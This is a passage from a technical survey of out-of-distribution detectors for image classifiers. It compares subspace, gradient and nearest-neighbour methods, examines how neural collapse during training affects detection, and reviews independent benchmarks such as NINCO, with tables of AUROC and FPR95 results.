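| Score | Regularised error | CoP | CoRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 84.60 | 84.83 | 88.02 |
| Energy | 88.81 | 89.42 | 92.61 |
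| ReAct | 95.76 | 95.49 | 95.98 |

CoP and the regularised error differ by no more than about 0.6 points, as expected, since they are nearly equivalent. CoRP adds almost four points to energy but only 0.2 to ReAct, the strongest of the three scores. With ReAct, the regularised error has the higher AUROC on iNaturalist, SUN and Places, so CoRP's small advantage comes entirely from Textures.

### Nearest neighbours and the cost per input

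The KNN detector uses the same scaled features, so it is a natural comparison. On the ResNet-50, KNN had an average AUROC of 85.01%, between those of CoP and CoRP. It needs much more computation per input, because it compares each feature with those of the whole training set.

| Detector | Time per image | Stored data |
|---|---|---|
| KNN | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| CoP | 0.035 ms | 22 MiB |
| CoRP | 0.086 ms | 29 MiB |

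The storage figure for CoRP includes the projection matrix and the mean but not the random weights, which add 8.4 million numbers, or 64 MiB at eight bytes each. That is still very little compared with KNN. Fang and colleagues describe the computation for CoP as constant because scaling takes almost no work, but this leaves out the projection that every PCA detector needs.

The energy term alone takes even less compute than CoRP. It averaged 86.17% and beat CoRP on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. CoRP had the higher average because of Textures, where it scored 98.14% and energy scored 85.99%. The kernel error, like the linear residual in ViM, therefore seems more useful combined with the logits than on its own.

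### Gradients and the neural tangent kernel

A gradient lists how much the network's output would change if each weight changed slightly, and it differs from input to input. GradPCA can score unlabelled inputs because it uses these gradients of the output rather than the gradients of the loss used in training, which require a label.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of two inputs is the inner product of their gradients. It measures how strongly a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. In well-trained classifiers, this effect tends to be strong within a class and weak between classes, a pattern known as NTK alignment. If alignment were perfect, all inputs of a class would have the same gradient. The gradients of C classes would then span at most C dimensions, or C − 1 after subtracting their mean, even in a network with millions of weights. This is the gradient counterpart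 of neural collapse.

A covariance matrix over millions of weights is too large to compute, but alignment suggests that the class means contain most of the structure. GradPCA uses these means as follows.

1. Compute the mean gradient of each class and the overall mean ḡ.
2. Subtract ḡ from the class means and form the C × C matrix of their inner products.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this small matrix and convert them into directions in weight space. By default, keep enough to hold 99% of the variance, as the columns of a matrix U.
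4. For a new input with gradient g, compute the score

   s = ‖Uᵀ(g − ḡ)‖ / ‖g − ḡ‖

This is the NECO ratio with a centred gradient in place of the feature, so a high score means ID.

### What the default version computes

By default, GradPCA takes gradients only with respect to the weights of the final linear layer. The logit of class c is the dot product of that class's weight vector and z, plus a bias, so its gradient is z with respect to that weight vector and zero with respect to the weight vectors of all other classes.

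*GradPCA* gives two different descriptions of how the default combines the C logits into one output. ItMentions taking the largest logit when describing the method, but averaging the logits when describing the experiments.

With averaged logits, the gradient consists of C identical copies of z/C. The copies cancel in the ratio, leaving ‖Uᵀ(z − μ)‖ / ‖z − μ‖, where U now contains the leading directions spanned by the class-mean features. This is a centred version of NECO, and the gradient adds no information to the feature.

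The gradient of the largest logit has z in the position of the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. Ignoring biases, the gradients of two inputs with different predicted classes therefore always have an inner product of zero, whether or not training has aligned the kernel. When there are many classes and their features have similar lengths, the score is close to the cosine of the angle between the feature and the mean feature of the predicted class.

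Both versions are easy to compute for the running example.

| Point | Role | Averaged logits | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary ID | 0.948 | 0.904 |
| 2 | OOD, outside the plane | 0.802 | 0.688 |
| 3 | OOD, between the classes | 0.365 | 0.069 |
| 4 | ID, strong response | 0.948 | 0.823 |
| 95% threshold | | about 0.50 | about 0.35 |

Both rank the four points correctly, and both reject point 3 but accept point 2, as NuSA did. The scores for averaged logits equal the NuSA scores, because the class means and the weight vectors span the same axis.

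### What the theory guarantees

The first theorem in *GradPCA* applies to any representation h(x), such as features or gradients. Let S be the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ over ID inputs. If h(x) has a component outside the span of S, and h is continuous at x, then x cannot be an ID input. This is because the average squared size of this component is zero over ID inputs. If x were a possible ID input, inputs close to it would also occur and, by continuity, would have a similar component, so the average would be positive.

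This guarantee holds in one direction only, since an input inside the span can still be OOD. It also requires that ID data never leave the span, so it doesn't apply to the running example, whose ID features vary in all three directions. A further theorem shows more generally that this kind of detector can't detect any OOD inputs if ID data already span every direction that h can reach.

Another theorem allows for errors in the estimated covariance. Suppose that S has rank exactly C, that its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is λ, and that the estimate differs from S by at most ε in any direction. An input is then certain to be OOD if the squared ratio is below

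1 − 2ε / (λ − ε)

This bound is zero, and therefore vacuous, once ε reaches a third of λ. A user does not know ε or λ, and the classes of a real network vary in more than C directions. The theorem also uses uncentred vectors, whereas GradPCA subtracts the mean. The theorem explains why low rank helps, but it does not give a threshold for a trained network.

### Whether gradients detect more

Seleznova and colleagues compared GradPCA with CoRP and with Guan and colleagues' linear method on a BiT network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROC in percent for six OOD datasets and the average FPR95. LSUN appears twice, once with cropped images and once with resized images.

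| Detector | SVHN | Places | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized | iSUN | Textures | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear PCA (Guan et al.) | 94.85 | 93.47 | 91.42 | 90.04 | 89.39 | 96.24 | 30.14 |
| CoRP | 98.70 | 97.31 | 98.91 | 89.45 | 87.32 | 99.96 | 23.12 |
| GradPCA | 96.58 | 93.56 | 98.42 | 88.93 | 87.34 | 99.24 | 27.87 |

CoRP beat GradPCA on five of the six datasets and trailed it by 0.02 points on the sixth. The linear method was best on the resized LSUN images and on iSUN.

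The main advantage claimed for GradPCA is consistency. Over six combinations of network and ID dataset, it had the highest average AUROC in the paper's summary and ranked near the top in most of them. On CIFAR-10, however, other methods did better. With the BiT network, GradPCA reached 95.96%, while KNN reached 98.95% and the Mahalanobis distance 98.43%, both using ordinary features. KNN stored only 10,000 training images. On a ResNet-34 trained directly on CIFAR-10, GradPCA scored 92.85% and KNN 94.06%.

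On the BiT network, fitting the subspace to the individual gradients in a batch, instead of to class means as in the default, raised the AUROC from 95.96% to 99.31% and cut FPR95 from 20.15% to 3.00%. Class means leave out variation within classes, so a subspace built from them treats some harmless variation as a deviation. If this variant also averages the logits of the final layer, it too is PCA on features, and the improvement does not come from using gradients.

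The other variant used gradients from an earlier block of the network, which do not reduce to final-layer features. It reached 98.00%, so those gradients contain useful information, but KNN and the Mahalanobis distance did slightly better.

On an ordinary workstation graphics card, GradPCA processed 2,654 images per second with a ResNetV2-50 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 2,815 for the energy score. On ImageNet it processed 128 per second, compared with 476 for the energy score and 376 for the Mahalanobis distance. Seleznova and colleagues attribute GradPCA's slowdown mainly to the larger weight matrix in the last layer. Fitting took about two minutes on CIFAR-10 and 90 minutes on ImageNet, about as long as one training epoch.

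Storing the ImageNet directions takes up to 7.5 GB, although the 99% rule usually keeps fewer than half of them. With averaged logits, nearly all of this storage is redundant because each direction repeats the same 2,048 numbers a thousand times. An equivalent detector on features would need about 8 MB. The default version's overhead therefore doesn't improve detection over a ratio on linear features. CoRP adds little overhead and outperforms scaled features in most tests, but most of the gain comes from scaling, which adds almost no overhead.

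## Training that changes how low-rank the features are

The detectors described so far take a network's features as given, and they work because ID features occupy few directions. Changing the training can make the features more or less low-rank. Stronger collapse might help detection by shrinking the ordinary variation that hides outliers. It might also hurt, because training changes the features of OOD inputs too, and a network that discards variation among ID inputs may also discard what distinguishes OOD inputs from them.

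Five papers, four of them 2026 preprints, are relevant to this question, and their findings conflict. None repeats another's experiments, so each finding below comes from a single study.

### Measures of collapse and rank

The first section measured neural collapse by comparing the covariance within classes with the covariance between them. Researchers call this measure NC1, and a lower value means stronger collapse. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, also use the effective rank of the features:

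r_eff = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ), with pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

Here the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the total covariance. If m directions share the variance equally, the effective rank is m.

The two measures don't always change together. The running example has an NC1 of 0.06 and an effective rank of 1.85. Suppose training shrank the variance of the second coordinate from 4 to 0.04. The effective rank would drop to 1.05, but NC1 would stay the same because it doesn't depend on that coordinate. Two studies can therefore both report stronger collapse after quite different changes to the features.

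### Collapse for detection, variation for transfer

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) used the same OOD images to study both detection, where a detector should reject the images as unfamiliar, and transfer, where the network's features should help a new classifier learn the images' classes.

The running example shows why the two aims can conflict. If the first coordinate's variance within each class fell from 1 to 0.04, the energy threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs would rise from 1.42 to about 2.68. The detector would then reject an outlier at z₁ = 2 that it used to accept, provided the outlier stayed there while the ID classes contracted. But if the second coordinate also stopped varying, a new classifier could no longer separate two unfamiliar classes that differ only in that coordinate.

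Harun and colleagues therefore gave each aim its own layer.

1. An encoder produces the features for transfer. An extra loss term discourages collapse by pushing each feature away from its nearest neighbour in the training batch.
2. A two-layer projector transforms these features for detection. Its weights are fixed in the symmetric arrangement that class means reach at full collapse, and it scales its output to length one.
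3. The classifier computes the logits from the projector's output.

For N features scaled to length one, written z̄ₙ, the extra loss is

−(1/N) Σₙ log minᵢ≠ₙ ‖z̄ₙ − z̄ᵢ‖

Up to constants, this estimates the negative entropy of the features. The entropy of a mixture of K classes is at most the average entropy of the classes plus log K. If every class shrinks to a point, the entropy of each class falls to minus infinity, and so does the entropy of the mixture. Rewarding high entropy therefore prevents full collapse.

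They trained three networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and tested them on eight OOD datasets, including birds, flowers and aircraft. They used the energy term for detection. The transfer error is the error of a classifier trained on the frozen features. The last two columns are averages in percent.

| Network | Layer | NC1 | FPR95 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | encoder | 2.175 | 87.62 | 41.85 |
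| | projector | 0.393 | 65.10 | 66.36 |
| ResNet-18 | encoder | 1.762 | 86.17 | 47.72 |
| | projector | 0.341 | 69.70 | 63.08 |
| ViT-Tiny | encoder | 5.769 | 90.89 | 52.63 |
| | projector | 2.748 | 83.16 | 63.53 |

In each network, the more collapsed layer detects OOD images better and transfers worse. But the two layers also differ in other ways, since the projector is closer to the output and classifies ID images better, with an error of 12.62% on VGG17 against the encoder's 15.52%.

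Changing one part at a time gives better evidence. On VGG17, replacing a trainable projector with the fixed one lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and FPR95 from 74.00% to 65.10%. Removing the length scaling raised NC1 to 0.579 and FPR95 to 68.93%. In both comparisons, stronger collapse (lower NC1) came with better detection (lower FPR95).

Other results in the same paper do not fit this pattern, so NC1 alone does not predict how well a layer detects out-of-distribution inputs. A projector with one layer instead of two had a slightly lower NC1 of 0.375, but its FPR95 was 87.37%. A wider projector had the lowest NC1, 0.320, with an FPR95 of 69.73%. On ViT-Tiny, the full method lowered FPR95 from 90.17% under ordinary training to 83.16%, although its projector was less collapsed than the ordinary network's features (NC1 of 2.748 against 2.467).

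The conflict between detection and transfer applies mainly when both use the same layer. Changing the encoder's normalisation method weakened its neural collapse, raising NC1 from 1.401 to 2.175. Transfer error fell from 51.96% to 41.85%, and detection at the projector also improved, with FPR95 falling from 69.47% to 65.10%.

### Compact classes and the Mahalanobis distance

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) reports that compact classes make detection worse. The experiment used CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each feature and the centre of its class during training. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this penalty raised the ratio of between-class to within-class spread from 2.5 to 7.5.

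The detector joins features from an early layer and the last layer, reduces them to 512 dimensions and scales them to length one. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. A small network combines this distance with the cosine similarity to the nearest class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Ray trained the network to separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers and random noise. Two of the three test sets also consisted of house numbers and random noise, though the house-number images were different from those used in training. The third contained 50 CIFAR-100 classes chosen to be unlike those of CIFAR-10.

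The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Version | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With CenterLoss | 91.63 | 89.55 | 99.80 | 93.66 |
| Without CenterLoss | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |
| With CenterLoss, last layer only | 89.88 | 89.67 | 98.57 | 92.70 |
| With CenterLoss, small network trained without house numbers | 92.22 | 89.14 | 99.97 | 93.77 |

The evidence against CenterLoss is a difference of 1.17 points between single training runs with and without it. Ray repeated only the version with CenterLoss, which averaged 93.37% over five runs with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. Its best run reached 94.48%, close to the single result without CenterLoss, so the difference may be partly or entirely due to chance.

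The benefit of the early layer, 0.96 points on average, is similarly uncertain. It appeared on house numbers and noise but not on the CIFAR-100 classes, which fits the idea that early layers respond to texture and colour. Every version used length scaling, so the experiment does not isolate its effect.

The full detector's lead over existing methods is also weak evidence about feature geometry. An ordinary Mahalanobis detector averaged only 67.90%, but its network had a classification accuracy of 87.06%, compared with 93.11% for the new detector's network. On house numbers, that baseline had an AUROC of 60.66%, far below the 93.92% that Lee and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-34 in 2018.

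Ray suggests that tight classes leave less room between them for outliers to stand out. But if only the ID classes shrank, the Mahalanobis distance of every outlier outside them would grow. Any harm must therefore come from changes to the OOD features or from the covariance estimate, which Ray proposes as another cause. The detector adds 0.00001 to each variance so that the covariance matrix has an inverse. With features of length one in 512 dimensions, the average variance per direction is at most 0.002. If CenterLoss pushes many variances below the added constant, the detector loses some sensitivity in those directions. Ray does not test this.

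These results do not directly contradict those of Harun and colleagues, who induced collapse in a separate projector and used the energy term. Ray compressed the features that fed a Mahalanobis distance. The two studies also measured collapse differently, and Ray reports neither NC1 nor effective rank. Researchers use the term "collapse" loosely. Both papers cite a study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as evidence that length scaling induces collapse and improves detection, but Yang and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that features close to collapse make detection harder.

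### Training on a single visual domain

Yang and colleagues describe a clearer way that collapse can cause harm. Many practical classifiers are trained on only one kind of image, such as microscope slides or satellite photographs. Whatever marks an image as a microscope slide is common to all the classes, so it doesn't help the classifier tell them apart, and the training objective does little to preserve it.

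A linear model shows the mechanism. Let an input be x = ya + s, where y is a label of 1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes the feature z = Ax, and weight decay penalises large entries in A. Any part of A that responds to directions at right angles to a adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so it is zero in the best solution. If a foreign image differs from a familiar one by a shift δ at right angles to a, then Aδ = 0, so both images have the same feature and no detector that uses this feature can tell them apart.

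Deep networks only approximate this. Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain datasets, holding out about a third of the classes for testing. The table gives the effective rank of the 2,048-dimensional features after ordinary training and after the remedy described below.

| Training images | Classes | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 12.1 |
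| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 117.1 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 47.0 |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 64.9 |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 389.3 |

On six datasets, the effective rank of the features nearly equals the number of classes. The features keep many more directions on the waste and rock images, which vary more within each class.

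The paper also includes a theorem for such networks. If ID and OOD features look alike inside the class subspace and both barely extend outside it, then distance-based and logit-based scores have nearly the same distribution for both. This result depends mainly on the assumption about OOD features, which holds only partly. On the six most collapsed datasets, OOD features extended further outside the class subspace than ID features in 28 of 30 tests.

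A small deviation outside the subspace can still produce a large Mahalanobis distance. Suppose training multiplied the third coordinate of the running example by 0.01 for every input. Point 2's third coordinate would fall from 2 to 0.02 and the ID variance from 0.04 to 0.000004, so this coordinate would still add 100 to the squared distance. The contribution becomes negligible only if the detector adds a relatively large constant to the variances. Adding 0.01, for example, would reduce it from 100 to 0.04.

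The results are consistent with this. Against images from foreign domains, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 of 25.55% and ViM 26.43%, compared with 52.69% for the energy term. (The paper describes FPR95 as the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector finds 95% of OOD inputs, the reverse of the usual definition.) Effective rank did not determine which datasets were difficult. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 6.34% on clothing and 12.67% on colon tissue, two of the most collapsed cases, but 52.22% on food.

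### The teacher-guided remedy

Yang and colleagues use a second network, DINOv2, as a teacher to preserve more of the information that would otherwise be lost. DINOv2 was trained on a broad range of images, and its weights stay fixed.

1. Compute the teacher's feature for each training image and subtract the overall mean.
2. Remove the directions that separate the class means. The remainder describes variation that the labels do not capture, such as style and texture.
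3. Train the classifier as usual, but add a small output branch that must predict this remainder from the classifier's own features. The extra loss is one minus the cosine between the prediction and the target.
4. Discard the teacher and the extra branch after training.

The extra task forces the classifier to keep directions along which the training images vary slightly, and foreign images may deviate further along those directions. The classifier is still trained on only one domain, so it never learns what foreign images look like.

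The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the eight datasets. "New classes" are the held-out classes from the training domain.

| Score | Foreign domains, ordinary | Foreign domains, remedy | New classes, ordinary | New classes, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 52.69 | 41.73 | 73.92 | 67.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 | 13.94 | 70.12 | 59.07 |
| ViM | 26.43 | 15.65 | 70.12 | 60.68 |
| Nearest neighbour | 34.98 | 22.71 | 70.28 | 68.39 |

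The remedy improved every score on both tasks, and classification accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. Accuracy fell most on yoga poses, from 84.8% to 80.7%. On the waste images, the remedy lowered the effective rank, so the paper's claim that the remedy reverses collapse on every dataset is too strong.

A Mahalanobis distance on the teacher's features detected foreign domains far better, with an FPR95 of 1.09%, so it is the better choice for foreign images when there is enough compute to run the teacher on every input. The teacher did worse on new classes from the same domain, with an FPR95 of 81.21%, because its features did not separate those classes well. The remedy combines some of the strengths of both networks and needs no extra computation per input.

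It helped less when the classifier itself started from DINOv2. The Mahalanobis FPR95 against foreign domains fell only from 22.30% to 21.46%, possibly because the teacher added little. The best weight for the extra loss also depended on the score. On satellite images, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 improved ReAct from 28.67% to 14.58% but worsened the energy term from 10.31% to 19.83%.

### Scoring the principal and residual parts separately

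Collapse can also hide a signal that the features still contain. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* attributes failures on visually simple inputs, such as handwritten digits, to collapse. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour detection adds up squared differences without dividing them by the variance, so the few directions with large variance dominate the distance.

The proposed detector, D-KNN, is post-hoc and changes only the score.

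1. Scale all features to length one, subtract their mean and split each into its projection onto the principal subspace and its residual.
2. Add the mean back to each part and scale the result to length one.
3. Measure the distance from each part to its k-th nearest neighbour among the corresponding parts of the training features.
4. Subtract the average ID distance for that part and divide by its standard deviation.
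5. Average the two results.

Step 4 puts both parts on the same scale, so a small but unusual residual can count as much as a large deviation inside the subspace. The table gives the FPR95 in percent for detecting MNIST handwritten digits.

| Network and training data | Energy | Nearest neighbour | D-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 24.2 | 2.1 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 31.3 | 2.3 |
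| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 62.9 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 19.1 | 83.5 | 54.9 |

On the Wide ResNets, separate scoring nearly eliminates the nearest-neighbour detector's failure. But the energy term already detected almost every digit on these networks, so they still carried the information needed to detect simple images. On DenseNet, the energy term fails but the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector works, and D-KNN makes it slightly worse. Whether digits are missed therefore depends on the combination of network and score, and collapse alone does not explain the misses.

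D-KNN is more convincing as a general improvement to nearest-neighbour detection. It lowered the average FPR95 for all four networks in the table, for example from 36.8% to 26.7% on the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 57.1% to 54.6%, and ReAct did slightly better with 53.6%. On noisy images, D-KNN reached an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 93.4% for the ordinary nearest-neighbour detector. The abstract of *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* instead reports a rise from 79.7%, which is the AUROC of the top softmax probability.

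The paper offers a proof that the detection error vanishes as collapse becomes complete, assuming that the gap between average ID and OOD scores stays fixed while the spread of the ID scores shrinks to zero. The work on single-domain training gives a reason to doubt that the gap stays fixed, because collapse can remove the OOD deviation too. The proof also sets no bound on the spread of OOD scores, so it limits how often the detector rejects ID inputs but not how often it accepts OOD inputs.

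Supervised contrastive learning also trains networks to form compact classes. It lowered the average FPR95 of ordinary nearest-neighbour detection from 30.3% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.1% to 42.7% on ImageNet. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* states that such networks often collapse more strongly, but gives no measurement for them. In Yang and colleagues' single-domain experiments, supervised contrastive learning raised nearest-neighbour FPR95 from 34.98% to 44.39% against foreign domains, but lowered it from 70.28% to 64.68% for new classes. Compact classes may therefore do less harm when the training images are diverse enough for the features to retain differences between domains, although the networks in the two sets of experiments were also trained differently.

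### Learning a subspace for outliers

All the methods above build their subspaces from ID data. Shen and colleagues also use sample outliers, images from outside the training classes that stand in for future OOD inputs. Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for ID features and another for outlier features while it retrains the network. After scaling each feature to length one, it computes two squared reconstruction errors, E_in and E_out, each measured from the mean of the corresponding data. The score is

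S = E_out − E_in

A high value means ID. (The paper writes "aux" instead of "out".)

Besides the usual classification loss, training has three goals:

- Each subspace should reconstruct its own data well.
- Each subspace should reconstruct the other data badly. The loss penalises errors below a chosen margin m, using max(0, m − E).
- The two subspaces should be close to perpendicular. If the columns of U_in and U_out are their directions, the penalty is the sum of the squared entries of U_inᵀU_out.

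The second subspace gives the detector evidence for an input being an outlier, in addition to evidence against it being ID. If both subspaces used the same centre, the score would simplify. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total length of the centred feature x would cancel:

S = ‖U_inᵀx‖² − ‖U_outᵀx‖²

In the running example, let the ID subspace be the first axis and the outlier subspace the third, with both centres at the origin. Once scaled to length one, point 1 scores 0.90 and point 2 scores 0.36. Point 2 would score 0.64 without the outlier subspace, so the sample outliers make it look less like an ID input. But the detector still accepts point 2, because the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about 0.25. RecOE can improve on this because it also retrains the network to move ID and outlier features apart.

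The simplified formula also shows that a deviation outside both subspaces lowers the score only indirectly, by reducing the share of the feature that lies in the ID subspace. The method therefore works best if future OOD inputs deviate in roughly the same directions as the sample outliers, or if retraining on those outliers also separates other kinds of unfamiliar input. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the outlier subspace is a proxy, because the full range of OOD inputs is unknown during training.

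Harun and colleagues argue against training with outliers because no sample can represent the endless variety of OOD inputs. They add that features trained to separate known outliers may lack the diversity needed for transfer. Shen and colleagues report better detection than recent baselines on several benchmarks, though their method requires storing two small matrices. Gains on such benchmarks are most informative when the test images differ clearly from the sample outliers, because they test the assumption about future inputs only in that case.

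## Independent comparisons: which detector works where

A detector's published results depend on the test images and the network, and its authors usually choose both. Tests by other researchers show how much the results change when someone else makes those choices.

### Test sets that contain familiar objects

Wang and colleagues built their own OOD dataset for ImageNet, OpenImage-O, because they distrusted the existing ones. Earlier researchers had picked whole categories from other collections by name, so the images could still contain ID objects.

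OpenImage-O was built from 125,436 photographs gathered from Flickr without a list of categories. For each photograph, a classifier proposed the ten most likely ImageNet classes. At least two people then judged whether the photograph belonged to any of the ten, comparing it with a similar ImageNet picture from each class. The dataset consists of the 17,632 photographs that they agreed belonged to none of them. Because people checked only ten of the thousand classes for each photograph, the dataset can still contain ID objects that the classifier failed to recognise.

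The other aim was variety, because a detector can do well on a test set of similar-looking images by responding to their common look. To measure this risk, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average AUROC of nine detectors on the BiT network from the best AUROC among them. The gap was 5.61 points on OpenImage-O, 6.06 on iNaturalist, 10.52 on Texture and 14.39 on ImageNet-O. The measure is rough, since a wide gap can also mean that one detector really is better. But Wang and colleagues' own detector, ViM, made its largest gains over the energy term on Texture and ImageNet-O, the two sets they consider easiest to exploit.

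Bitterwolf and colleagues found ID objects in 59.5% of the sampled images from Places and 41.6% of those from SSB-hard, both common test sets, compared with 4.9% in OpenImage-O.

Contamination on this scale makes scores hard to interpret. A detector that rejected every true OOD image in Places, but treated the images with ID objects like any other ID images, would have an AUROC of only about 70% and an FPR95 of about 57%. In Guan and colleagues' ResNet-50 tests, the energy term reached an AUROC of 82.86% on Places and ViM reached 77.80%. Both must therefore rank many pictures of ID objects as unusual, perhaps because the object is small or in the background. A higher AUROC on Places may partly reflect how well a detector tells scenes from close-up objects.

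Removing the ID images from the OOD test set also changes the gap between detectors. For a ViT on Places, FPR95 fell by 19.6 points for the top softmax probability and by 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance, the better detector, had classified more of the ID objects as ID, and these were counted as errors in the contaminated set.

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore assembled NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and discarded any that contained a visible ID object or that were ambiguous. Many of the classes closely resemble ImageNet classes, which makes NINCO a hard test.

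### ViM and the Mahalanobis distance on NINCO

The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the 64 classes, for some of the 26 classifiers in the comparison. JFT-300M is a very large image collection from Google.

| Network | Pre-training | Top softmax probability | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | ImageNet-21k | 51.9 | 36.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 32.6 |
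| ViT | none | 69.5 | 68.1 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 69.4 |
| BiT | ImageNet-21k | 67.8 | 63.2 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| BiT | none | 78.8 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 64.1 | 73.5 |
| SwinV2 | ImageNet-21k | 51.1 | 40.0 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 72.4 | 77.9 | 85.9 | 69.5 | 78.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | JFT-300M | 63.2 | 61.5 | 87.4 | 68.7 | 89.2 |

ViM beat the top softmax probability on 17 of the 26 networks, though on one of them by only a tenth of a point. It was the best of all eleven detectors on two networks, the pre-trained BiT and a small pre-trained ConvNeXt. The relative Mahalanobis distance beat the top softmax probability on 22 networks. On the pre-trained ViT, ViM led on the older, contaminated test sets, but the Mahalanobis distance beat it on NINCO.

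Pre-training on ImageNet-21k helped ViM a lot on both the ViT transformer and the BiT convolutional network. But on SwinV2, which was also pre-trained, ViM and both Mahalanobis distances did worse than the softmax baseline, while the energy term did much better.

Even the best combination, the Mahalanobis distance on the pre-trained ViT, failed badly on particular classes, which an average over 64 classes hides. It accepted as in-distribution 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which the network tends to confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the photographs of doughnuts, which it confuses with bagels. The seals can be recognised in principle, since a ViT that classifies all the ImageNet-21k categories labels 92% of the seal photographs as fur seals.

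### Plain images and short features

Bitterwolf and colleagues also made 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, that any good detector should reject. They counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of its images. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several sets on at least 21 of the 26 networks. On a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image, while the top softmax probability and a cosine score accepted none of them.

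ViM's formula suggests one reason. Because α matches the average virtual logit to the average largest logit, the average log-form score over the training inputs equals the mean log of the top softmax probability. For a confident classifier, this is only slightly below zero. At the origin that ViM uses, the residual and all the logits are zero, so the score is −log C, or about −6.9 for a thousand classes. ViM therefore rates a feature near the origin as more familiar than an average training image.

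The short features of plain images may lie near that point. The energy term alone would flag them because their logits are small, but the loss of the residual term outweighs this. A cosine score avoids the problem because it ignores feature length. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot be complete, because on the pre-trained ViT, ViM accepted all the white images but none of the black ones.

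### ViM against the energy term on convolutional networks

Guan and colleagues reran ViM on two ordinary convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Network | Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Energy | 89.95 | 85.89 | 82.86 | 85.99 | 86.17 |
| ResNet-50 | ViM | 87.13 | 81.67 | 77.80 | 96.74 | 85.83 |
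| MobileNetV2 | Energy | 88.91 | 84.50 | 81.19 | 85.03 | 84.91 |
| MobileNetV2 | ViM | 77.47 | 70.24 | 68.26 | 92.65 | 77.15 |

ViM adds the residual to the energy term, and this made detection worse on three of the four datasets. With MobileNetV2, detection was more than ten points worse on each of the three. ID objects in the test images cannot explain the decline, because detection also got worse on iNaturalist, which contains almost none.

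The likely cause is that the residual carries little information. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, reconstruction error on unscaled ResNet-50 features worked well only on Textures. ViM's α does not adjust for how informative the residual is, so an uninformative residual has as much influence as a useful one.

The energy term was also a stronger baseline here than in Wang and colleagues' tests. On their ResNet-50d, a close relative of the ResNet-50, it averaged 15 points less, and ViM beat it by 18 points. The two comparisons used different trained weights and partly different OOD datasets, so neither result is wrong. ViM's advantage over the energy term depends on how well the energy term already works.

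Guan and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, which is a reason for caution, but Zöngür and colleagues list almost the same average for ViM on a ResNet-50. ViM's loss does not extend to convolutional networks in general. In Guan and colleagues' tests on networks trained on CIFAR, ViM beat the energy term in three of four averages over seven OOD datasets, with its largest lead on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 (87.37% against 82.88%).

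### How pre-training and fine-tuning change transformers

Networks in a public collection differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training. In *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024), who later proposed *Mahalanobis++*, compared 296 ViTs with similar architectures but different training. Of these, 222 were trained on labelled images, either ImageNet-1K alone or ImageNet-21k followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. The rest began with CLIP pre-training.

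Networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k gave the best detectors. With the Mahalanobis distance, the best of these networks had an FPR95 below 30% on NINCO. With the largest logit instead, FPR95 ranged from about 45% to 60%.

A small change in fine-tuning could make the Mahalanobis distance fail on the simple synthetic images. Most networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had an FPR95 of about 0% on these images when fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01, but none got below 30% with a rate of 0.03. Classification accuracy didn't predict which networks would fail, since some that failed had an accuracy above 84% and some that passed had only 79%. The largest logit detected these images almost perfectly on all the networks with this pre-training.

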